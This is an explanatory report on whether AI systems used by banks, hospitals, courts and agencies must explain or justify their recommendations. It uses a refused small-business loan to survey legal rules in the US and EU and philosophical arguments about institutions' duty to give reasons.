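# Should AI systems have to justify their recommendations to the institutions that rely on them?

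## What it means for an AI system to justify a recommendation

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies increasingly act on the output of AI systems that nobody can fully understand. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses one example, a palliative care tool that researchers at Stanford University built to predict from health records which patients will die within three to twelve months. A system in this role is an adviser whose recommendations an institution accepts or rejects. Philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and financial regulators disagree about whether an adviser must also give reasons that people can understand, partly because "giving reasons" can mean several different things.

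The disagreement has practical consequences. In November 2018 Stefano Pasquali, head of liquidity research at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, told a conference that the firm had chosen not to deploy two neural networks. One forecast market volume, and the other forecast redemption risk, the risk that investors pull their money out of a fund. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models* that the networks had beaten other models in tests. BlackRock's analysts shelved them because they could not explain the output to senior management, who Pasquali said "want to see something they can understand."

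An earlier Risk.net article, *BlackRock to use machine learning to gauge liquidity risk*, gives Pasquali's reason for wanting neural networks. Many features affect liquidity, and their effects do not simply add up. Neural networks capture such patterns well, but the patterns are hard to explain to a board. In The DESK's *Technology tipping point was years ago, says BlackRock research chief* (2023), Pasquali still welcomed the new AI systems but insisted on understanding what happens inside them.

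This doesn't show that BlackRock was right. The account comes from one researcher's remarks at a conference, and if the networks did forecast better, the firm gave up some accuracy for comprehension. It is also unclear what would have satisfied the senior people. They might have wanted to know how the networks worked, why a particular forecast came out high, or just what grounds there were for believing it.

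### A loan application

Suppose a joinery firm with nine employees asks its bank for a loan to buy a cutting machine. The bank's adviser, a neural network trained on past business loans, estimates a 12% chance that the firm will default. The bank's limit is 8%, so the adviser recommends refusal. A credit officer is the reviewer, the person in the institution who decides whether to follow the adviser. The firm's owner is the affected person, someone outside the bank who is affected by its decision.

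The 12% is a prediction, which the bank turned into a decision to refuse by applying an 8% limit that people at the bank chose. Jasmine Leonard emphasizes this difference between predictions and decisions in a 2018 post for the RSA, a British charity. Her example is a doctor who prescribes a drug because it has cured similar patients before. The doctor's prediction that the drug will work explains the decision to prescribe it, and the drug's past record justifies the prediction, even if nobody knows how the drug acts on the body. Leonard concludes that decisions need explaining while predictions only need justifying. That conclusion is controversial, but one can distinguish predictions from decisions without accepting it. For example, the owner of the joinery firm could grant that 12% is a fair estimate and still object that an 8% limit is too strict.

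### What moved the adviser and what makes the refusal right

An explanation describes what led a model to produce an output, while a justification gives reasons that show a recommendation or decision to be right or acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it.

Suppose the adviser's estimate came out high mostly because the firm's bank balance drops close to zero at the end of every month. This explains the estimate but doesn't settle whether the bank has a good reason to refuse, since the balance may drop because the owner pays his staff and suppliers promptly on the last day of the month. Now suppose the credit officer learns that the firm's largest customer has just gone bankrupt. This is a strong reason to refuse and so justifies the refusal, but it doesn't explain the 12%, because the adviser had no information about it.

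Philosophers commonly distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody actually acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). The entry gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motive doesn't support the policy, though the policy may still be good. If an honest minister introduces the tax because it will reduce child obesity, her motivating reason is also a normative reason.

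Babic and colleagues apply the distinction to AI, arguing that an explanation ought to supply the motivating reasons behind an output and a justification ought to supply the normative ones. The fit is a little awkward, because it is doubtful that a neural network has motives. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recognises reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anyone. For a model, "what moved it" can therefore just mean what caused the output, and the distinction that matters for the joinery firm still holds.

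A normative reason also depends on a standard for judging the action, and people can disagree about which standard applies. Babic and colleagues describe a man, John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it for him. His plan serves his own aim, but it puts other people at risk when he could have gone to his doctor, so on balance he should not do it. Similarly, a bank might reduce defaults by refusing every firm in a poor district. That is a reason to refuse them by the standard of the bank's profits, but it might still be unfair to the firms.

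A justified decision can turn out badly, too. Leonard points out that relying on a system that is right 99% of the time may have been reasonable even in the 1% of cases where it was wrong. An unjustified decision can also turn out well. If the bank refuses the joinery firm on flimsy grounds and a fire then destroys the workshop, the refusal saved the bank money, but the credit officer could not have used the fire as a reason. Some philosophers hold that what a person ought to do depends only on facts within her reach, while others say that there is one verdict relative to all the facts and another relative to what she knew. An institution can only ask its reviewers for a verdict based on what they could know.

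People know less about their own reasons than one might think. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise asks whether a loan officer who refuses credit knows every factor in her decision and how much each one counted. Her view of the economy may have played a part, or a hunch about the applicant's second source of income. She can still list the main grounds for refusal, and others can judge whether they are good ones.

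### Who is asking

The credit officer has to be able to defend what she does with each file. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, about what they look for in AI tools. Accuracy and legal compliance came first, because a system without them is a liability however transparent it is. Ease of understanding then determined whether people trusted a tool, used it and could defend its results. This matches the BlackRock story, where the networks were accurate enough but too hard to understand. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and twenty interviews can show what professionals say they value, which may differ from what improves their decisions. Still, it gives a believable picture of what the credit officer needs, which is an explanation she can put in a file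 note or give to a committee rather than the network's full mechanics.

The model validator works at the bank but is independent of the team that built the adviser. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) notes that supervisors expect banks to have such specialists check machine-learning models for lending. A validator learns very little from one refused loan. He wants to know how the adviser behaves across all the firms it might assess, such as whether its estimates rise as debts rise, or become erratic for types of business that were rare among the past loans. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, calls an account of a model's general behaviour "global" and an account of a single output "local". Developers, validators and regulators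 mostly want global accounts, while individual customers mostly want local ones.

The supervisor is the public authority that oversees the bank. Its staff must judge whether the bank understands the risks it is taking, and whom to hold responsible if the loans go bad. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. They also worry that poorly understood models could add to risk across the financial system, a problem no single bank is placed to deal with.

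The owner of the joinery firm asks for a justification in order to act on it. US law entitles a refused applicant to the principal reasons for the decision, which Debevoise says the applicant can use to check the bank's information for errors, decide whether to appeal, and work out what to change before applying again. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a layperson may find a technical report less useful than a sentence stating that the loan would have been approved with debts 15% lower. Leonard is more sceptical. An applicant turned down for having no credit history cannot go back in time and build one, and knowing the reason does not help him prove that he would have repaid.

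I would be easy to satisfy one of these people and fail the others.

A letter to the owner listing exactly which figures counted against him could leave the validator with no idea how the adviser treats other firms. The owner may also want both an explanation, so that he can catch a mistake in the data, and a justification, so that he can argue with it.

### Why the makers cannot read their own model

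An interpretable model is simple enough in form for people to follow directly how it reaches each output. One example is a scorecard that a bank uses to assess firms. Every firm starts with 100 points, loses 10 for each missed payment in the past two years and gains 2 for each year in business, and the bank refuses any firm below 85. A firm with three missed payments and five years in business gets 100 − 30 + 10 = 80, so the bank refuses it. Anyone can see that with one fewer missed payment it would have scored 90, above the cutoff. Short decision trees, which lead through a series of if-then questions, are also interpretable.

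A neural network also does arithmetic, but far more of it. The software multiplies each fact about the firm by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. It does this many times in parallel, then passes the results to another layer that does the same, and so on until the last layer produces a single estimate. The weights are set by training, not chosen by a person. Training adjusts them little by little until the network's estimates fit what happened to the past loans.

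The makers of a neural network know the training procedure and can print out every weight, but they can't say what each weight means. No single weight stands for "poor cash flow", and because the calculation at each layer is nonlinear, the effect of one fact depends on the others. A low month-end balance might raise the estimate for one firm and lower it for another. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that such networks can have more weights and other adjustable numbers than there are examples in the data, and that nobody can conclusively trace an output back to particular combinations of inputs. They cite research suggesting that people can keep track of only about seven rules at a time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. Language models also pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

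A model is opaque, as the term is used here, if people cannot follow its path from input to output even with full access to it. Secrecy is a different problem, and disclosure would help with it. A vendor may refuse to show a bank how its model works, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a 2024 British survey in which half the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from outside suppliers.

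The bank could replace its network with a scorecard, whose calculation is itself the explanation. Or it could keep the network and use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation after each output, for instance by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour for inputs close to this firm's. Because a post hoc explanation is separate from the calculation, it can be clear and plausible but wrong about what the network did. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what actually produced the output.

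### Two words with opposite meanings

Official documents usually discuss this in terms of "explainability" and "interpretability", but they do not agree on which is which. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability concerns why a model produced an output, and interpretability concerns how its inner workings arrived there. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute, reverses these meanings, using "explainability" for the how and "interpretability" for the why, including what the output means for the user. NIST is now revising the framework. Debevoise uses the words roughly as NIST does, while Evite and colleagues use "ease of understanding" instead.

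So a bank that promises its regulator an "explainable" adviser could be promising an account of how the network works internally or a list of the main factors behind each refusal. Plainer terms are less ambiguous. From here on, "explanation" refers to what produced an output, "justification" to what makes a recommendation or decision right or acceptable, and "interpretable" only to models that people can follow directly.

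### What people disagree about

People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what the bank owes the joinery firm. Some think an institution with power over others must be able to give its own reasons for using it, and cannot hand that duty to a machine. Others want reasons mainly as a safeguard, so that the credit officer can catch an adviser that is mistaken or pursues an aim nobody at the bank intended. Reliabilists think a good enough record of accuracy justifies following the adviser, whatever goes on inside it. Another group wants institutions to use only interpretable models for decisions this serious. Others, including Babic and colleagues, would require the bank to justify its decision or its use of the adviser, but not to explain the model.

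## What reasons institutions must already give

Existing rules settle part of this disagreement, but what they require depends on who is asking. A refused borrower can often demand to know what counted against him. A bank supervisor mostly wants evidence that the bank has tested its model and knows when not to trust it. Very few rules require anyone to trace how a model gets from input to output.

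### The refused applicant

The clearest duty comes from US credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or to cite the lender's internal policy. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and suggests giving no more than about four.

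In this report's terms, this is a duty to explain, not to justify. In the commentary's example, a lender that refused someone partly because his car was old has to tell him so, even if he can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why the car's age counted against him. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, limit which factors a lender may use, but a notice can be complete even if the applicant thinks the reason it gives is a bad one.

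A lender that uses a scorecard can find the principal reasons with simple arithmetic. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. Suppose that, on the scorecard from the previous section, firms that barely pass average two missed payments (−20) and four years in business (+8). The refused firm had three missed payments (−30) and five years in business (+10). It scored 10 points lower than those firms on missed payments and 2 points higher on years in business, so the letter should cite missed payments.

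A neural network has no column of points to compare, so the bank needs another way to find out which inputs raised the estimate. It will usually use feature attribution, a post hoc method that assigns each input a share of the output. If the attribution is wrong, the letter is wrong too, and the applicant cannot tell.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on this problem. In May 2022 it took the position that a lender cannot excuse vague or missing reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. In September 2023 it warned lenders against checking the closest reason on the bureau's sample form when the real reason was something else, such as a pattern in the applicant's purchases. An agency can easily withdraw circulars, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. But these two only interpreted Regulation B, which requires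 lenders to give the actual reasons whether or not the circulars are in force.

European data protection law imposes a similar requirement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." Lawyers argued for years about how much information this required.

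In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a similar kind of sentence for laypeople. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

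These rights have limits. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a credit officer sign each refusal. The Court made that harder in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR also protects only individuals, so a company that is refused a loan doesn't have these rights.

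The EU's AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the decision as a whole. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision can ask the institution what role a high-risk AI system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. An institution could arguably answer both questions without knowing how the model worked inside. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), lawmakers have postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

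### Citizens and defendants

Public agencies had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used AI. The US Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency that turns down a written application to briefly state its grounds. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend the decision with new ones later. In the EU, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's own administration to give reasons for its decisions.

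The *Chenery* rule requires more than the credit notice does. The agency's reason must be the one it acted on, and must also be good enough to survive review. This is difficult for an official who has adopted an opaque model's output, because a sound reason she works out later isn't the one she acted on. She could say that she relied on the model because it has a good record, but it is unclear how far a court would accept this as grounds for refusing a particular person. Courts defer to agencies on technical modelling, but they expect the agency to explain its methods and assumptions.

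Criminal courts have tried a different solution. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant in Wisconsin objected to the judge's use of a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose method the vendor kept secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and required them to justify the sentence with other factors that would support it on their own. Even when a judge states those factors, it's hard to know whether the score influenced her anyway.

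### The reviewer

Some rules are meant to help the person who decides whether to accept the advice. Article 13 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the institution can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and overrule it. Both articles follow the new timetable. Neither bans opaque models. Article 13 requires information that helps to explain outputs only "where applicable," so a maker whose system can't supply any may still be able to comply.

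US medical law makes reasons optional for software that advises doctors, but software that omits them can be regulated as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software from that regulation. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

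The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the condition by telling doctors what the software is for, what data it needs, roughly how its method works and how well it did in validation. The doctor also needs to see the patient-specific information behind the recommendation. In an emergency, she has no time for this kind of review.

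A developer whose software fails the test can still sell it, but the software then counts as a medical device, and the developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The agency has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, where neural networks are common. A hospital may therefore lawfully use a system whose reasoning its doctors cannot check, provided that somebody has checked its performance. Reliabilists and their opponents argue largely about whether checking performance is an adequate substitute for checking reasoning.

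### The bank's supervisor

The main guidance on how US banks should check their models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, which had been in use since 2011.

The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge. Objective experts should criticise a model throughout its life, and they need enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get it changed. The challenge isn't effective if the lending department can ignore a fault that a validator finds.

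Validators are also supposed to test a model's conceptual soundness, which means examining its design, assumptions and data and the tests its developers ran. For a traditional model, they can rely largely on theory. An economist can explain why higher debts should make default more likely, then check that the model's estimates fit that pattern. But nobody has a theory of what each weight in a neural network should be. SR 26-2 says that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating theory. On a natural reading, the "or" means that a bank could compare its network's estimates with those of a second model without ever explaining how either one works.

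In outcomes analysis, another part of validation, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened. This involves no account of how the model works. If the adviser gives each of 500 firms a 12% chance of default, about 60 of them should default. If 110 do, the bank can tell that something is wrong without knowing the cause.

SR 26-2 also has little legal force. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several older documents, including a 2021 handbook that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe as having updated the 2011 guidance for AI. They report that in 2021 the OCC defined explainability as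 the extent to which a bank's staff reasonably understand how an AI system reaches decisions and what it decides. The replacement guidance covers staff understanding much less.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The Federal Reserve calls them novel and rapidly evolving, and says only that a bank's general risk management should guide its controls on them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many of the problems themselves. This is a big gap, because when a language model reads a loan file and writes a recommendation, people will want to examine the reasons for it.

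In April the three agencies promised a request for information on model risk, covering generative and agentic AI, "in the near future." The law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), published in May, still described it as only a plan. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has since separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' computer systems. The joint request seems not to have appeared by November, when the OCC went ahead alone.

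On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary systems too. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at what would happen if a system failed and how freely it can act, rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that helps staff draft memos.

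Explainability is one of several factors in the OCC's sample scoring method, which considers whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for its legal duties, such as credit-refusal notices, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The same article reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements and leaves banks' existing legal obligations unchanged, while acknowledging that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that the framework's wording is permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could"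 consider.

Reuters reported in October that US regulators were pressing banks on whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). But an audit trail might record every step an agent took without recording the reasons for it.

### Supervisors elsewhere

Other countries' supervisors say more about explainability, but they don't require it everywhere either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States, and found that only a couple of documents mentioned explainability outright and that it was mostly implicit. For example, a board can't challenge a model it doesn't understand, and developers can't document a model's logic if they don't know it. Canada's draft came closest to an explicit test,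 asking validators to make sure the people concerned could understand the model.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles for banks describe explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Banks must understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. The principles also list explainability as a factor in judging a model's complexity, so an opaque model can receive closer scrutiny without being prohibited.

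In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published voluntary principles under which a firm would, on request, clearly explain to customers what data it used to make an AI-driven decision about them and how the data affected the decision. In November 2025 the Authority proposed fuller guidelines on managing AI risk, under which firms should match their controls, including explainability, to the importance of each use of AI.

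The International Association of Insurance Supervisors offers the most detailed set of options. In its 2025 paper, as summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it recommends that supervisors require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially when a system materially affects customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple systems, or use a complex one only to challenge and refine a traditional model. It could also run a complex system alongside feature attribution tools, while recognising their limits. If the risks are high and the tools inadequate, it should consider a simpler model.

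The advice is weakened by an exception for highly complex systems that nobody can explain to the desired level. For these, the insurer should consider other safeguards, such as tighter data management and human oversight, and document them. This exception is hard to reconcile with the advice to consider simpler models, and insurers and their supervisors are left to choose between the two. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would go further and openly allow some less explainable models that perform better. A later section discusses their proposal.

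### What the joinery firm's bank needs to know

Suppose first that the bank in the loan example is American. Regulation B covers business loans, but its requirements depend on the firm's revenue. If revenue was $1 million or less last year, the bank must give the owner its reasons for refusing the loan or tell him he has a right to them. If revenue was higher, he may have to ask for the reasons in writing within 60 days of learning of the refusal.

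Either way, the reasons must be the real ones. If the credit officer refused because of the adviser's 12% estimate, the letter should mention the low month-end balances that led to it. She can't cite the bankruptcy of the firm's largest customer instead, even if it sounds more convincing. If she set the estimate aside and refused because of the bankruptcy, she must cite the bankruptcy. Under the commentary, a lender that combines a scoring system with human judgment must take the reasons from whichever part the applicant failed.

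For its supervisor, the bank should have test results, a record of the model's limits and an independent validator with the power to get the model changed. SR 26-2 applies because the model is a neural network that produces a number. If the bank replaced it with a language model that wrote a recommendation, the OCC's looser framework would apply instead, but the bank's duty to the owner would not change.

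A European bank would owe the firm less explanation, and how much would depend on the firm's legal form, not its size. If the business is a company, neither the GDPR's rights nor the AI Act's rules on credit scoring cover its application, since both protect individuals. If the owner traded under his own name, he could invoke the GDPR now, at least where the officer approves the estimate without real review, and the AI Act once its duties take effect.

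An American bank needs to know which facts drove the estimate. It can't find them by inspecting the network, so it has to trust a separate method to identify them. The bank doesn't need to know how the network's weights combine to give 12%, or why low month-end balances are associated with default. It also doesn't have to defend the 8% limit to the owner, although he might care about that more than anything else in the letter.

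## The case that institutions owe reasons they cannot delegate

Some philosophers think that institutions with power over people's prospects owe them more than the law requires.

Proponents argue that a bank, a court or a benefits office can change the course of someone's life, and the person often has nowhere else to go. Whoever holds that kind of power over people owes them reasons for how they use it. But an institution can only give reasons it has. If the credit officer refuses the loan because a neural network produced 12%, and nobody at the bank knows what the 12% rests on, she can honestly tell the owner only that the refusal came from the network, which gives him nothing to dispute or correct. The bank owes him reasons even if it bought the network from a vendor, because his complaint is against the bank. So the bank has to get reasons out of the network, find reasons of its own,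 or stop using the network for these decisions.

The weakest step is the claim that "the system said so" is no reason at all. If the network has a better record than any credit officer, its estimate seems to be a reason to refuse an applicant, and reliabilists think it is a good one. One answer is that the bank could send every refused applicant the same sentence about its network's record, so none of them could use it to find a mistake in their own file.

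In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) calls arguments of this kind procedural. They concern how an institution reaches its decisions, so they can apply even when the outcomes are good.

### The Houston teachers

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poor teachers, and used its ratings to help decide whom to fire. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) reports that teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

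In a similar dispute, Houston's teachers' union sued the school district in federal court in 2014. The district used EVAAS, a model run by the software company SAS, to score teachers by how much their students' test results improved, and it set out to dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers couldn't recalculate their own. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a wrong score, because changing one teacher's score could change everybody else's.

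In May 2017 the judge let part of the case go forward. He found that teachers facing dismissal had no meaningful way to check their scores, so the policy might violate their constitutional right to due process. But he rejected the claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise measures. The two sides settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

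The ruling protected the teachers' chance to check a calculation but didn't make the district defend the measure. A neural network could meet that standard if the bank disclosed it. Anyone with the weights and the firm's data could rerun the calculation and get 12% again, but the owner still wouldn't know why the network produced that figure.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh thinks people need explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and navigate an institution's rules. People want to have a say in the rules, to know them in advance so that they can plan around them, and to get mistakes corrected afterwards. Her example of someone who can do none of this is Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without ever learning the charge.

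Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom an interest justifies a right only if the interest is weighty and under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and the right isn't so burdensome that somebody could reasonably reject it. She therefore limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control goods such as credit. It doesn't apply when the stakes are low.

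Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness can't replace an explanation, even if it is easier to provide. Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a number of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence and no lawyer in the family would probably not have complained, because they couldn't tell whether "red" was a fair ground for rejecting anyone.

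She wants the bank to give the owner a surprisingly general explanation. It should tell him its rules and the main reasons for them, including the reason for the 8% limit. (She calls this a "normative explanation"; this report calls it a justification.) It should also tell him what firms like his generally have to do to become safe borrowers, which is different from listing the inputs that raised his estimate. If he learned only that low month-end balances counted against him, he could move payday to the first of the month and look safer without being any safer.

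Vredenburgh wouldn't require the bank to trace how the network reached 12%. It could keep a complex model for deciding and use a simpler one, tested against the first, to state the rules. She cites an Australian system that sent people notices of welfare debts as a case where a general account was enough. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest their notices without knowing the details of their own case. She would also give people free expert help, much as caseworkers once helped welfare claimants in Indiana find out which form they had forgotten to sign.

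This makes the right practical, but only if the simple model represents the complex one reasonably well. Vredenburgh thinks explanation techniques are already good and cheap enough in most cases. Where they aren't, she would rule out opaque procedures for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements, if people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. She is more permissive about benefits. Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. According to MINT Research (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, though explanations sometimes matter.

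### Legitimate authority

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from the public instead of the refused applicant. He thinks that people who govern others must pursue good ends, do so in the right way, and have the right to do it, and that the governed must be able to tell whether these conditions are met.

Lazar imagines a town where a computer secretly picks 100 residents at random to hand out fines for littering and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, she can't show that she has any authority over you, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. He therefore holds that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether those who govern them do so legitimately. He calls this the publicity requirement and thinks officials who use opaque systems can meet it only if they can explain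 how the systems decide.

On Lazar's account, institutions owe this duty mainly to the political community. If the joinery firm really was a bad risk, its owner may have no complaint about an improper process that reached the right answer, but the rest of the community does. The institution doesn't have to write an account of each decision as long as it could supply one when asked, and an account of the whole system may be enough. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what such an account would cover: the decision rules, whether the training data are suitable evidence, how robust the process is, and whether it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. It is hard to show that a neural network decides for the right reasons without some idea of what drives its outputs. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy, but allows "credible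 substitutes" for reasons and doesn't require anyone to dissect every output.

This may not cover the joinery firm. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, and his main examples are government agencies and social media platforms. One bank that turns down one firm is hardly governing it. But if most banks bought the same adviser, its vendor would strongly influence which of the country's small firms could borrow. Lazar has a similar worry about COMPAS, the risk tool from the *Loomis* case, because its maker can influence decisions in many courts at once.

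### Reasons that everyone could accept

The third version comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power must rest on "public reasons", meaning reasons that citizens with different moral and religious views could all accept. Reuben Binns applied this to algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). An algorithm relies on assumptions about what counts as evidence and what matters, and Binns thinks the institution using it must be able to defend those assumptions with public reasons. The bank would have to defend both the use of month-end balances and the 8% limit.

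Jocelyn Maclure (2021) takes a stricter view and wants the law to make organisations show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. One objection is that humans are opaque too, since a good doctor can't always say how she reached a diagnosis. Maclure answers that institutions make up for this with court proceedings and administrative reviews that bring reasons into the open, and he thinks no comparable process turns a model's code into reasons.

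Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this answer backfires in medicine. Doctors prescribed lithium for years without knowing how it worked, and few people think that was illegitimate. Clinical trials, safety reviews, funding decisions and professional guidelines made it acceptable, and AI tools can go through much the same institutional processes. If Maclure wants to know how the tool works, he is asking for more than public reason has ever required of medicine. If he only wants good reasons for allowing the tool, the existing reviews can supply them even when the tool is opaque.

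Da Silva thinks the current reviews aren't good enough. He would raise the standard of evidence and add regular outside audits, and he defends opaque tools mainly where the risks are lower. But if a tool kept performing well on varied groups of patients and an attribution method then gave a bizarre account of which inputs mattered, he would investigate further and leave the tool on the market.

I think this is a convincing reply for medicine and a weaker one for lending.

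A trial can show whether patients do better when doctors follow a tool's advice, but a bank never finds out whether the firms it refused would have repaid. The medical tool is also meant to make patients better, which is usually what they want, whereas the owner and the bank want different things from the 8% limit. Testing the adviser, however thoroughly, would not show the owner that the limit is fair.

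### Four purposes of giving reasons

Some lawyers object that all these arguments rely on a practice designed for humans. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes behind the law's requirement that people give reasons: making decisions better and more just, facilitating due process, respecting human agency, and strengthening the authority of whoever decides. They argue that giving reasons serves most of these purposes by changing how a human decides. An official who knows she must explain herself takes more care and worries about what colleagues or an appeal court will think. They add in *Lost in Translation* (2023) that a model is under no such pressure, so in their view explanations of its output fail at the first three purposes and succeed only at the fourth.

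If one looks only at the network, better decisions are the aim that giving reasons most clearly fails to achieve, because the network produces 12% whether or not anyone will write to the owner afterwards. But the bank also has a credit officer. If she has to write down why low month-end balances justify a refusal, she might check the account and notice that the money goes on wages. The objection is aimed at machines that have replaced the human decision-maker, so it is somewhat weaker when a person still decides, unless she just copies the machine's reasons into the file.

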